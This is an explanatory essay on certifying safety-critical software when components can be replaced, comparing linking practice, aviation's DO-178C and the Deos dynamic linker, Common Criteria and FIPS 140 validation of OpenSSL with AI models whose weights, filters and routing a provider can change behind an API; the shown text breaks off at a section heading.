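# Certifying AI systems whose model can change behind an API: what safety-critical linking practice does and does not teach

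## What the linking rule says and what lies behind a model's API

Software certification is the formal approval of a program for a use in which a failure could injure people or expose secrets, such as flying an aircraft, dosing a drug or encrypting messages. An assessor examines one version of the program, along with the software it depends on, and issues a certificate for that version. ("Certificate" here also covers what some fields call an approval, a validation or a conformity assessment.) Engineers have long had to decide what happens to a certificate when someone replaces one of the parts. They now face that question in a new form, because many products send some of their work over the internet to an AI model on another company's computers. That company can change the model, or the software around it, even if the product itself stays the same.

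In its older form the question is about linking, the step that joins a program to code other people have written.

### Source code, libraries and linking

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates each source file into machine instructions. If the code calls a function defined elsewhere, such as a square root function from a library (a collection of ready-made functions), the compiled file holds only the function's name. The linker matches these names to the functions and produces a program that can run.

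A linker can connect a program to a library in two ways. In static linking, the linker copies the library code into the program file. This fixes the library version well before the program runs, and QNX's *Dynamic Linking*, a manual page for an embedded operating system, points out that nobody can change it without linking the program again. In dynamic linking, the library stays in a separate file, and the linker only records in the program which library it needs. When the program starts, another tool finds that file on the machine and joins the two. If somebody has replaced the file, the program gets the new one.

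Dynamic linking is popular because one copy of a library serves every program on the machine, and a bug fix reaches all of them the next time they start, whereas a statically linked program keeps the bug until somebody rebuilds it. A program can also choose which code to load while it is running. QNX gives the example of a disk driver that contains no file-system code. The driver finds out what kinds of partition are on the disk and only then loads the modules it needs.

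In an invented example, a hospital program calculates a dose at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The pump accepts only whole milligrams, so the program calls a rounding function from a maths library. For a 25-kilogram child the exact dose is 2.5 milligrams; the library rounds halves up, so the pump delivers 3. A year later the library's maintainers switch to rounding halves to the nearest even number, an accepted convention that avoids an upward drift in long sums. A child of the same weight now gets 2 milligrams, a third less, although nobody has changed the dosing program. A nurse who tests the program on a 35-kilogram patient won't notice the change, because 3.5 rounds to 4 under both conventions.

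If the manufacturer had linked statically, the program file would contain the old rounding function and the new library would not affect it. With dynamic linking, the program starts using the new function after the hospital's next system update.

Something similar has happened in brain imaging. Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, ran the same analysis software on two Linux systems whose standard C libraries dated from 2006 and 2013. In one package, FSL, they traced differences to the exponential, sine and cosine functions, whose results had shifted by one unit in the last binary place. The effect depended on what the software did next. Removing everything but the brain from the scan gave identical results for all 150 subjects. Sorting the cortex into tissue types gave different results for all 150, but the differences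 were too small to see, with an average overlap of 0.9997 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the software outlined the small structures deep in the brain, only 12.7% of 2,250 outlines matched exactly, and the worst overlap was 0.59.

They also traced the calls to the maths library for one subject's scan. The two systems agreed for the first 43 million calls. Then a cosine came out differently, and within another million calls the two runs were calling different functions, probably because rounded numbers set the length of some loops.

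Static linking reduced the differences between systems but did not eliminate them. The main programs of a second package, Freesurfer, carry their libraries inside them, yet Glatard and colleagues still found small differences between the two systems in six subjects, probably because two of these programs opened some of the operating system's libraries anyway. Two static builds of the same Freesurfer version also gave different values for the thickness of the cortex in one region. Static linking therefore only holds a version in place, and the next build may behave differently. *Neurodesk*, a 2023 paper on portable imaging software, reports a similar problem with newer versions of FSL. One version gave different results on several systems because it loads shared system libraries when it runs, though the numerical differences were milder this time.

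### The rule

An online encyclopedia's article on linkers lists certification among the disadvantages of dynamic linking. According to the article, a program and its libraries might be certified "as a package, but not if components can be replaced". It applies the same point to automatic operating-system updates in critical systems, because the operating system and the libraries are both part of a "qualified environment". This is the exact software and hardware on which the evidence for the certificate was gathered.

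The rule's wording, "can be replaced" rather than "have been replaced", is stricter than it looks. Taken literally, it rules out a certificate from the first day if a swap is possible, so no product that calls a model on a provider's servers could ever have one. On a looser reading, the certificate is sound until somebody makes a replacement, and the difficulty is finding out when that happens.

The article cites no source for any of this. The rule is plausible engineering common sense, but how far certifiers follow it is an open question that only their practice can settle. There is reason to expect exceptions, since a dynamic linker has been certified for use in aviation. Following the rule to the letter would also leave security vulnerabilities unfixed, because fixing them means replacing the library.

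### What a certificate asserts

A certificate records that an assessor examined a stated configuration against stated requirements and found the evidence good enough. It doesn't guarantee that the product is safe in general, or that later versions will be.

Certificates under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, cover only the versions and configurations named in the product's security specification. If a product goes from version 1.0 to 1.0.1, the certificate does not apply to the new version, according to the CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), which sets out the scheme's rules on changes, gives examples of a "changed" product, including a new release, the certified version with bug fixes applied, and the same version on a different hardware or software platform. The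 last example is the same idea as the qualified environment, since the product is unaltered and only what surrounds it has changed.

The rule is strict even about a bug fix because a test result is an observation of one configuration. Applying it to another assumes that the difference between the two does not affect the property tested. In the dosing example that assumption is false, and no number of tests on the old library would have revealed this, because the old library rounded correctly. Somebody has to look at the difference itself. An engineer who reads the new rounding function can see that only exact halves are affected, keep the results of every test that doesn't involve one, and repeat the rest. But the engineer can do this only if they know that the function has changed.

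The Common Criteria apply this reasoning through a procedure called change impact analysis. The developer describes each change, identifies the evidence it affects, updates that evidence, runs regression tests and submits a report. If the certifying authority decides the impact is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate. If it decides the impact is major, evaluators examine the product again, reusing as much of the old evidence as they can, and the authority issues a new certificate. A later edition of these rules, from February 2024, is now in force. FMV (2025), the Swedish certification body, bases its procedure on that edition and describes the aim as extending a certificate to an updated version without a full new certification.

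Practice here is therefore less strict than the encyclopedia's rule. Components can be replaced and the certificate updated to cover them. This is possible because the developer knows about the change, can describe it, and submits it to the authority before the new version is added to the certificate.

A certificate can also become outdated when attackers find new techniques, even if every component of the product is frozen. CCDB provides for a "re-assessment" in that case.

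### One request through a provider's system

Suppose the hospital's supplier improves the dosing program so that nurses can type a note in plain English. The program sends the note to an AI model, which returns the child's weight and the name of the drug. The program reaches the model over the internet through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format in which one program sends requests to another.

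The model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. The serving stack is everything else in the provider's system that affects the answer. The table follows one request from end to end, and its last column lists the replacement the provider can make at each point without any change to the customer's program.

| Point on the path | What happens there | What the provider can replace |
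|---|---|---|
| Model name | The customer's program names the model it wants | The version behind the name, unless the provider has promised to keep it fixed |
| Router | The system chooses which model will run | The routing rules, and so the model that answers |
| System prompt | The server assembles the text that the model receives | The provider's own instructions and the layout of the text |
| Input filter | A separate check examines the request | The filter, or how readily it triggers |
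| Weights | The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text | The weights |
| Numerical precision | The hardware does the arithmetic to a set number of digits | The number format, the chips, the arithmetic routines |
| Sampling | The system draws the next piece from those probabilities | The method, and any setting the customer leaves at its default |
| Output filter | A check examines the answer as it forms | The filter, or how readily it triggers |

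Real systems don't always keep to this order. In Anthropic's API for its Claude models, the filter triggers the routing. *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that several Claude models come with safety classifiers that can decline a request. A customer can ask the API to retry declined requests automatically on whichever other model Anthropic recommends for that kind of refusal. Anthropic keeps the routing on its servers and does not publish it model by model. The customer's code stays the same when the recommendations change, which the documentation presents as a convenience, and for most customers it surely is. Once a conversation has fallen back, later requests in it usually go straight to the second model for about an hour. This arrangement closely resembles QNX's disk driver, except that the driver's owner also has the modules.

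According to the same documentation, customers can instead choose up to three fallback models themselves, for purposes such as "pinning a model your application has qualified", a phrase that uses the language of certification. In both modes the response includes the name of the model that produced it, so a customer who checks can at least tell when a different model answered.

The provider also determines part of the text that reaches the model. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an engineer on OpenAI's coding agent, describes how this works at OpenAI. The customer's program sends instructions, a list of tools and some input, and the server decides how to arrange them in the prompt. The server also writes the system message, which carries more weight than the other three kinds of message in the prompt, including any from the customer. A supplier could thus keep all of its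 own instructions under strict version control and still not know everything the model reads. For long conversations, Bolin describes an API function that condenses the earlier exchange into a shorter, partly encrypted list, which replaces the original.

Filters deserve more attention from certifiers than they are likely to get, because they can greatly change a product's behaviour without any change to the model's weights. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic then rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests across its products, the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model fell by about 85%. The announcement lists interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms as examples of questions that should now get through.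 Although the model's name did not change, a medical product that relied on Fable 5 with fallback switched on could have had such questions answered by one model in July and another in late August.

A program may also fail to recognize a blocked request. Anthropic returns a refusal as a normal, successful response, with empty content if the classifier stepped in before the model produced anything. A dosing program that checks only for error codes would treat this as an answer. OpenAI's filters can cause silence or delay. Its *Safety checks* describes holding back a streamed answer while further checks run on a user who may be breaking OpenAI's policies; if the check fails, no text arrives. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* confirms that such checks apply to OpenAI's API as well as to its consumer products.

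The output filter can also cause a single answer to come from two models. If a Claude classifier intervenes partway through a streamed answer and fallback is on, the second model continues from the text the first had already written. A marker shows where the switch happened, but a program has to check for it.

The remaining points leave no such markers. Providers can store weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, which is the maths-library problem on a much larger scale. A language model writes text in small pieces, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so a rounding difference that changes one close choice can alter everything after it. If the sampling settings allow randomness, the same note can also produce two different replies within a minute although nobody has replaced anything, so a changed answer is weak evidence of a changed component.

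### Identity, control, scope and surviving evidence

Four questions show how the hospital's position changed between the two versions of its program, and they apply equally to an aircraft computer or an encryption module.

The question of identity is whether anyone can name the exact component and check that it is the one in use. The hospital can do this for the maths library, which is a file on its own disk. A technician can compute a checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with the one on record. For the model, the hospital has a name in a response. The provider supplies that name, which may be reliable, but the hospital hasn't checked it. The sample responses in Anthropic's documentation have a field for the model but none for the version of the classifier.

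A dynamically linked library and a model behind an API also differ in who can change them. The hospital's administrators can postpone a library update, or restore the old file if the new one misbehaves. The supplier can also link the library statically. Neither the hospital nor the supplier can do any of this to model weights it doesn't hold. The encyclopedia's rule treats dynamic linking as the risky arrangement, but whoever runs the machine normally still controls the replaceable part, which they don't when the model is behind an API.

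The supplier and the assessor have some choice about the certificate's scope. They could certify the dosing program together with one model version and a stated set of filters, in which case they need to know when any of those changes. They could instead certify only the supplier's own code and treat the model as an untrusted source. The program must then check every reply, for example by showing the nurse the extracted weight and asking for confirmation. The second certificate is much easier to keep valid, but it establishes much less because it doesn't cover how often the model gets the weight wrong.

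After the rounding update, most of the hospital's test results remain valid, and an engineer can say which ones and why. After a change of weights, the results for the pump, the user interface and the dose arithmetic also remain valid. But for the tests of how well the model reads nurses' notes, there is no changed function an engineer could read to see which notes the new weights handle differently. The supplier has to rerun those tests unless it has another argument for keeping the old results, and it must first find out that the weights have changed.

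## Aircraft software: fixed configurations and a certified dynamic linker

Aviation is a good place to test the encyclopedia's rule because regulators there have assessed software for more than forty years and at least one aircraft operating system links its libraries at start-up. Most approvals rest on DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a month later as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way of meeting the airworthiness regulations and lets applicants propose others, according to its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency keeps its own guidance as close to this circular as practicable, according to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using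 EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what would happen if the software failed. Safety engineers work out the worst effect of a failure and assign the software one of five levels. Each level has its own objectives, which are results the developer must demonstrate, for example that every requirement has a test. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

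| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that struggles to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: an inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
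| E | None | 0 | 0 |

At Level A, the evidence must cover the machine instructions. LDRA's *DO-178C demystified*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools, explains that tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A decision with six yes-or-no conditions has 64 combinations, but seven tests can be enough. Compilers and linkers sometimes add instructions that match no line of source code, and Level A requires developers to verify those too. The results are therefore specific to one executable, and some of the evidence may no longer apply if a developer links the same source code with a different linker.

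### Identifying the software on the aircraft

An approval for one executable is of little use unless people can tell which executable the aircraft is running. The developer therefore keeps a baseline, an approved set of versions that can change only through a controlled procedure. The software configuration index lists what is in the product. A second index records the compilers, linkers and other tools, so that somebody can rebuild the same file years later.

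Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to the agency's own staff, the approved design consists of the configuration index, the requirements, the design description, the source code, the executable and a closing summary of the work. For Level D software, the FAA circular removes the source code and design description from this list but keeps the executable.

Before an official test, inspectors compare the equipment with the paperwork. They check that the engineers took the right files from the controlled library and followed the approved instructions for building and loading them. They also look for the expected part number, version and integrity check in the unit itself. Before a flight test, the FAA wants confirmation that the correct version has loaded and will start.

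Maintenance staff can load new software into an aircraft that is already in service. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for the industry guide *Guidance for the Management of Field Loadable Software* describes such software as a part with its own part number, which staff can read electronically on the aircraft. Loading a new version does not change the hardware's part number. An airline can therefore replace software much as it replaces a hardware part. The FAA adds that the equipment should guard against corrupted or incomplete loads, and that nobody should be able to start loading by accident during flight.

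The part number identifies the release. The integrity check, a checksum of the whole file, shows whether the bits still match that release. A common type, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), catches accidental damage but gives little protection against deliberate changes, because an attacker can compute a new CRC to match the altered file. Cryptographic modules need a stronger check at start-up.

DO-178C also allows for "user-modifiable" software, which an airline may change without a new review by the regulator if the changes stay within limits set during the original approval. On the strictest reading of the encyclopedia's rule, no product containing such software could be certified.

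### Analysing a change

Like the Common Criteria, the FAA expects a change impact analysis from anyone who modifies approved software. AIA (2022), a report from the US aerospace industry's trade association, recommends identifying both the parts engineers intend to change and the parts they leave alone but may affect. In the hospital example, the dosing program would be in the second group because nobody edited it, but it calls the function that changed.

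The FAA circular *Reusable Software Components* (2004) gives a fuller procedure. Engineers trace the change from the requirements through the design and code to the tests, and choose which tests to repeat. They check that the program still fits in memory and finishes on time. They also look for changes in the data that components exchange, the way one component controls another, the settings of compilers, linkers and loaders, and the barriers that separate critical software from the rest. The circular's examples of a serious change include a memory margin below 5%, a timing margin below 10%, and a need to redo more than half of the coverage analysis for the connections between components.

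If the changed rounding function were in a maths library that an autopilot and a cockpit display both use, the memory and timing analyses would probably find nothing. Tracing would show every place where either program rounds a number, and engineers could check whether an exact half can occur there and whether the difference matters. The display might tolerate an error of one in the last digit, but a loop that feeds its own output back in might not, as the brain-imaging software showed.

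Approved software can also have problems even if it hasn't changed. Before reusing it in a new installation, the applicant must review its service history, including open problem reports and airworthiness directives (binding orders to correct an unsafe condition), and plan a fix for anything that could affect safety in the new aircraft. If the history is acceptable, the software level is high enough and the software needs no modification, the applicant can reuse the original approval. Under the FAA circular, this can apply even to software approved under the standard's first edition, from 1982.

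### Whether the standard requires static linking

*Architectural Unsuitability of Linux for Airborne Avionics OS* (Lu, 2026) points out that DO-178C mainly sets objectives for how people develop, verify and control software, and does not prescribe one particular way for programs to run. The standard does require a known configuration, and static linking is one way to get it.

Lu, an independent researcher, nevertheless raises a serious objection to dynamic linking on Linux. The libraries a program receives there can depend on the machine's environment and the loader's configuration, so two aircraft with the same program file could run different code. Lu argues from documented features of Linux and took no measurements, but the brain-imaging packages did behave this way on ordinary Linux machines. The objection applies when the linker may find different files on different machines, which it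 can't do if an integrator has fixed the set of files in advance and the equipment checks them.

### Deos

Deos is a real-time operating system, which guarantees each task its share of processor time when the task needs it. Its vendor, DDC-I, says that Deos has held Level A certification since 1998 and that its dynamic linker also meets Level A. DDC-I's 2015 white paper, *How to Certify Your Code Once*, describes how the linker works.

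Developers compile each application and each library into a separate file with its own CRC. They verify each file and package it with its requirements, tests and reviews. The integrator, the company that assembles the system, then writes configuration files, which end up in a single binary file called the registry. The registry determines which programs start automatically, how much memory and processor time each one gets, and which devices each may use.

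When the computer starts, Deos loads every program into its own protected region of memory and connects the program's function calls to the libraries it needs. Two applications can share one copy of the maths library's code, but each has its own copy of the library's data, so neither can overwrite the other's. Linking does not alter the files, so their CRCs still match afterwards.

DDC-I uses this design to argue against static linking. Fixing a bug in a statically linked maths library changes the file and CRC of every program that contains a copy. Engineers then have to verify each program again, partly because they do not trust the workstation's linker to have linked it correctly. On Deos only the library changes, and its developers can verify it separately. Static linking can therefore make each fix more expensive for a company that expects to fix its libraries.

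The argument holds for the files, but a matching CRC shows only that a program is the same, and an unchanged program can still behave differently, as the hospital's dosing program did. DDC-I itself notes that a new version of a library may need more working memory than the old one, which can crash a program that calls it even if the program itself is unchanged. The integrator can solve this by raising the program's memory quota in the registry.

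That repair changes the registry, which needs verification too. DO-178C calls such a file a parameter data item, meaning data that affect a program's behaviour without changing the program. Developers must verify the file together with the executable, unless they have already tested the executable over the whole permitted range of values. The nearest equivalents for a language model are its sampling settings and system prompt.

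| Part of a Deos system | What has to stay the same | What to do if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Program or library | Every bit of the file, which the CRC checks | Verify the new file and analyse its effect on the programs that use it |
| Interface | The functions on offer, and what they do | Examine every program that calls them |
| Registry | Memory and time quotas, access to devices | Verify the new values with the programs they govern |
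| Hardware | The processor family | Supply a new hardware library for another board; recompile for another family |

The last row comes from DDC-I's *Minimizing Change Impact* (2020). According to DDC-I, the core of Deos runs as the identical file on two Arm processors, the LS1043A and the i.MX8, with the same Level A evidence. A separate, dynamically linked library contains the code that differs between them. The Common Criteria would count a move to another board as a change to the product. DDC-I reduces the work this takes by confining the difference to one file, but someone still has to test the combination.

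### The FAA's scheme for reusable components

The FAA approves aircraft, engines and equipment, and an operating system on its own is none of these, so calling one "certified" is shorthand. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) quotes Marty Gasiorowski, a certification manager at Honeywell, who said that no standard authorization existed for operating systems because those authorizations apply to avionics functions. Companies that wanted credit for earlier work had to negotiate with individual FAA offices case by case.

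The FAA's 2004 circular AC 20-148 offers a more regular route for reusing a software component. A developer first takes the component through approval as part of an actual aircraft or piece of equipment. If that product is approved, the FAA writes an acceptance letter for the component. The letter lists the exact document numbers and revisions, the target hardware, the developer's assumptions and any known problems. Another company can then use the unchanged component within the letter's limits, and the FAA won't review the component's data again unless a safety or performance concern comes up.

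The letter does not cover a changed component. The stakeholders have to analyse the change and have the component accepted again as part of a project. This is the looser reading of the encyclopedia's rule.

An acceptance letter also leaves plenty for the integrator to do. For each objective in DO-178B, the edition in force at the time, the developer claims full, partial or no credit and states what remains. The circular lists the work that a component's developer usually cannot complete:

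- integration tests, with the other software and on the real hardware
- analysis of timing, memory and the connections between components
- tests with abnormal inputs, and tests of the barriers between programs
- tests specific to the installation, on the bench, on the ground and in flight

Most of this concerns how the component behaves in a particular system, which the developer could not have known. The integrator also has to confirm that the developer's assumptions still hold, for example that the compiler options haven't changed. If an assumption fails, the integrator can no longer claim the credit that depended on it.

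The developer also takes on lasting duties. It has to keep a list of every company that uses the component and set up a way to share reports of problems in service. It must also preserve the data others would need to modify the component if the developer went out of business. An airworthiness directive on any system that contains the component may end the component's reusable status. If an integrator changes the component without the developer's help, the integrator becomes responsible for all the objectives.

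A developer may keep its source code and design from customers by placing them in escrow, provided the FAA can inspect them. The customer then relies on evidence it has never seen. An AI company that guards its weights could accept a similar arrangement without handing its model to anyone. It would have to tell the regulator about changes, and the escrowed version would have to be the one actually running.

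Companies were slow to take up the scheme. Jeppesen (2009), a maker of electronic charts for aircraft, announced almost five years after the circular came out that its letter was only the second the FAA had issued. The FAA still lists the circular as active.

DDC-I describes the circular as the regulatory foundation for the savings the company promises. *Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics*, DDC-I's summary of a paper presented in May 2026, estimates that reuse cuts the cost of recertifying a derivative system by 50–70% and shortens integration from 18–24 months to 6–9. These are a vendor's estimates for its own approach, and the summary names no aircraft programme behind them. Some saving is very plausible, since DDC-I puts verification at 60–70% of the cost of developing Level A software. A project's savings will depend on how much of the circular's list its integrator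 has to work through.

### Machine learning: fixed and learning models

Machine learning causes a problem for DO-178C that dynamic linking does not. The code that runs a neural network is fairly short and does much the same arithmetic for every input, so a handful of tests can exercise every line but reveal very little about the network's outputs, which depend on the weights. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, as they can a line of ordinary code. Regulators have had to look for other evidence, such as the quality of the training data and the model's performance across the conditions in which it will operate.

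Aviation regulators have started with models that stop learning before approval. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static once training ends, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service. A learned model can have a part number and a checksum like any other file, and a retrained model is a new version that needs its own analysis. A learning model may change during its first flight, so that it is no longer the version the assessor examined.

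EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, similarly covers models trained in advance and leaves learning during operation for later. ARP6983, or ED-324 in Europe, is a development standard that EUROCAE and SAE, an engineering society, are jointly writing for aircraft systems that use machine learning. It also starts with models that have finished training.

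The FAA's roadmap is a plan for future work, so an applicant cannot gain approval by complying with it. EASA's concept paper is guidance published ahead of formal rules. The agency opened consultation on a first set of proposed rules in November 2025, when the joint standard was still a draft. In May 2026, DDC-I still recommended that companies confine AI to less critical parts of a system "until regulatory frameworks mature".

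DDC-I suggests running the AI at a lower assurance level in a partition, a protected region with its own memory and share of processor time. The evidence for the critical software then remains valid even if the AI modifies itself. However, a partition cannot stop the crew from acting on a wrong figure from the AI, which could endanger the aircraft even when the partition works perfectly. The FAA's circular on reusable components lists changes to information that the crew uses to make decisions among those that could harm flight safety. Engineers would still have to limit what the AI's answers can influence, or give the crew an independent way to check them.

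A model behind an API fits neither of the FAA's categories well. Its weights may stay the same between requests, so it isn't learning in service, but the provider can retrain it and serve the new version under the same name. Under aviation practice, the new version would count as a new part that the holder of the aircraft's approval had neither analysed nor accepted.

Aircraft companies can replace software components and keep their approvals, even when a linker joins the components at start-up. This works because the approval holder authorizes each new component, has someone analyse its effects beforehand, and can check on the aircraft that the intended file is installed. The obstacle with a model on a provider's own servers is that the provider decides on each update and the customer has no file to check.

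## Cryptographic modules: when a security patch ends a validation

An aircraft manufacturer can usually choose when to replace a software component, but users of encryption software often can't. Once a flaw is public, attackers can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Yet installing the fix usually means running a version that nobody has certified.

This conflict is easy to see in FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. These modules are the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs documents and generates keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the programme that checks modules against the standard. An independent laboratory tests each module, then the programme's staff review the results and issue a certificate, called a validation. The programme has validated over 5,000 modules,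 according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016).

US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptographic protection. For compliance purposes, NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext, however strong the encryption is.

### What the certificate covers

NIST's *Certificate #4282* covers a module from OpenSSL, an open-source library that many programs use to encrypt their network connections. The certificate names two versions, 3.0.8 and 3.0.9, and the machines the laboratory tested them on, such as a Mac Mini with Apple's M1 chip running macOS 11.5.2. Hurst (2026) notes in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that anyone who runs a module on a different system is outside the tested configuration, even if the programme's rules allow it.

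A certificate applies only to what is inside the module boundary, a defined perimeter around all the module's components. In OpenSSL 3, the validated encryption algorithms are inside the boundary and the code for network protocols is outside. A small boundary makes it easier to keep a validation, because fewer changes affect the module. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a presentation from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, recommends the smallest usable boundary. In August 2026, OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* listed 87 vulnerabilities found since the first OpenSSL 3 module and marked nine as definitely affecting the module.

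A small boundary also means the certificate covers less. A vendor can't describe a product as validated just because it contains a validated module, and NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. A program could call a sound encryption function and then write the key to a public log file.

### Two generations of OpenSSL

Developers linked OpenSSL's older validated module, the FIPS Object Module, into their programs, much as the hospital's supplier could link its maths library statically. Since version 3.0, the validated module has been a "provider", a separate file that a program loads while running. Both designs check the module with a digest, a kind of checksum that is stronger than the CRCs in aircraft software because an attacker can't practically create a different file with the same value.

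| Step | Older FIPS Object Module | OpenSSL 3 provider |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The developer compiles the approved source code into an object file | The developer compiles the approved source code into a library file, called fips.so on Unix |
| Join to the program | The linker copies the module into the program | The program loads the file at run time |
| Record the digest | The link step stores it in the finished program | An install command stores it in a configuration file on each machine |
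| Check the digest | At start-up, the module computes it again from its code in memory | On loading, the module computes it again from its file |
| Replace the module | The developer links the program again | The administrator replaces the file and repeats the install command |

The newer design makes it much easier to patch everything outside the boundary. OpenSSL's *README-FIPS* explains how to build the provider from validated source code and the rest of the library from a newer release. Its example combines version 3.1.0 of the main library with version 3.0.0 of the validated provider. Under its support policy, OpenSSL keeps validated providers compatible with every supported release from 3.0 onwards. Keeping the provider in a separate file lets administrators update the uncertified code without touching the certified part, whereas the encyclopedia's rule counts replaceable components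 against certification.

Static linking makes this harder, because customers depend on the manufacturer for a new build. Hurst notes that one program can contain several versions of OpenSSL, for example one for network connections and another for encrypting stored files. The manufacturer may be the only one who knows which of them an update replaces. The validation programme accepts both kinds of linking. Hurst lists separate certificates for the static and dynamic builds of AWS-LC 4, a module from Amazon.

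### What the digest proves

A matching digest shows that the module has not changed since somebody recorded the digest. The check detects damaged files and updates that replace the module without anyone rerunning the install command.

A matching digest doesn't show that the module is the validated version, because the install command computes the digest from whatever file it finds. If an administrator installs an unvalidated provider by mistake, the digest will still match every time. An attacker who can change both the module and the configuration file can also make them match. Somebody still has to compare the version with the certificate and confirm that the developer built it from the approved source. For the older module, OpenSSL published a fingerprint of the source archive so that developers could check where their copy came from.

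A match also does not mean that the code is free of flaws. A flawed module passes the check every time it starts, and repairing its file makes the check fail until the administrator records the new digest.

### How a flaw passes through the scheme

One of the nine vulnerabilities, listed as CVE-2024-13176 in a public catalogue of security flaws, affects ECDSA, a method of signing data with a secret key. An attacker who can precisely measure how long the module takes to compute a signature may learn something about its secret inputs. As a workaround, OpenSSL advises users to avoid making such signatures where an attacker could be running software in the same data centre, a possibility that public cloud customers can't easily rule out.

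The developers fixed the flaw by changing the source code. Compiling the new code produces a new file, which the laboratory hasn't tested. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that the original version keeps its validation but the patched version has none. Users must therefore choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one without validation.

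Users of OpenSSL's own modules had to choose between the fix and a validated version for at least 19 months. The fix was available by April 2025, when OpenSSL released version 3.5 with it. In August 2026, OpenSSL's certificates still covered only 3.0.8, 3.0.9 and 3.1.2, all of which predate the fix. The first validated version with the fix was 3.5.9, which the programme certified in November 2026.

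The 3.1.2 module had at least three known flaws on the day it received its certificate, because the vendor had frozen the code before the wait for validation began. OpenSSL (2024) announced in January 2024 that it had submitted the module, and OpenSSL (2025) announced the validation 14 months later. By then the signature flaw already had a CVE number, as did two other flaws in the module that let an oversized key keep the program busy for a long time.

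OpenSSL's next module seems to have avoided the worst of this problem. OpenSSL submitted version 3.5.4 in October 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025), but the certificate covers 3.5.9. The developers fixed two more flaws inside the module, in versions 3.5.6 and 3.5.7, and probably updated the submission during the review to include those fixes.

### Getting the validation back

A vendor doesn't have to start again after every change. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) provides twelve kinds of submission, and these are the ones that matter most here:

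| What changed | What the laboratory does | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects security | Confirms this and repeats the affected tests | The new version joins it |
| Only the platform | Repeats the algorithm tests and the full regression tests on the new platform | The new platform joins it |
| Code that fixes a published vulnerability | Confirms that nothing else has changed, then runs the affected tests and a set of regression tests | The new version joins it, and the old one normally loses its validation |
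| Less than 30% of the security features | Repeats the affected tests and the full regression tests | The programme reviews the updated module without treating it as new |
| More than that | Tests the module as a new one | The module needs a new validation |

The vendor applies the 30% limit separately to each kind of feature, such as algorithms, security services and self-tests, so changing two of ten approved services counts as a 20% change. This is a crude measure of risk, since one wrong line in a random number generator can do more damage than a rewrite of several minor services. But in every route that allows code changes, the laboratory has to do its own change impact analysis and rule out unintended changes. A laboratory that didn't test the original module needs the source code of both versions to do this.

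The route for published vulnerabilities dates from May 2018. Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018) describes how an industry group worked for two years to get it. Under the older edition of the standard, NIST waived its fee for fixes to these vulnerabilities to encourage vendors to submit them, according to atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*.

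When a vendor uses this route, the version run by customers who haven't installed the fix normally loses its validation. The manual allows an exception if users can avoid the flaw by following the module's security policy, and OpenSSL tries to keep older versions valid wherever possible. Version 3.0.9 fixed a flaw that could crash or stall the module on 64-bit ARM processors, and OpenSSL (2024) announced one such update to certificate #4282, which then covered both the old version and the new one.

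All these routes start after the vendor has made the change. Medical regulators, by contrast, can approve some changes in advance.

### How long the queue is

Testing a simple software module takes two to four months, according to Lawlor, but the whole process takes 13 to 15 months, and much of the remaining time is spent waiting. In September 2025 the programme had 236 modules in process and, by Lawlor's estimate, about 15 staff. NIST hoped to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and to eliminate it by the middle of 2026.

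Snapshots of NIST's public list show how long individual modules waited. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security module shows at least 377 days on the list up to June 2026, 301 of them with the status "Review Pending". An Intel module that joined the list in June 2025 spent at least 341 days on it, according to sec-certs. It waited 250 days for its review to begin, and the reviewers and the laboratory then needed only about three months.

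These figures don't measure how quickly vulnerability fixes are approved, because NIST's list tracks only full submissions and general updates. NIST calls the vulnerability route expedited, and it probably is much faster. But it helps only if the vendor hires a laboratory and submits the fix, which OpenSSL does at its own discretion.

NIST is also trying to automate parts of the process. Its *New Publication* presents a draft guide to submitting test evidence in a standard, machine-readable form. The agency took comments on the draft until June 2026.

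### FedRAMP's update streams

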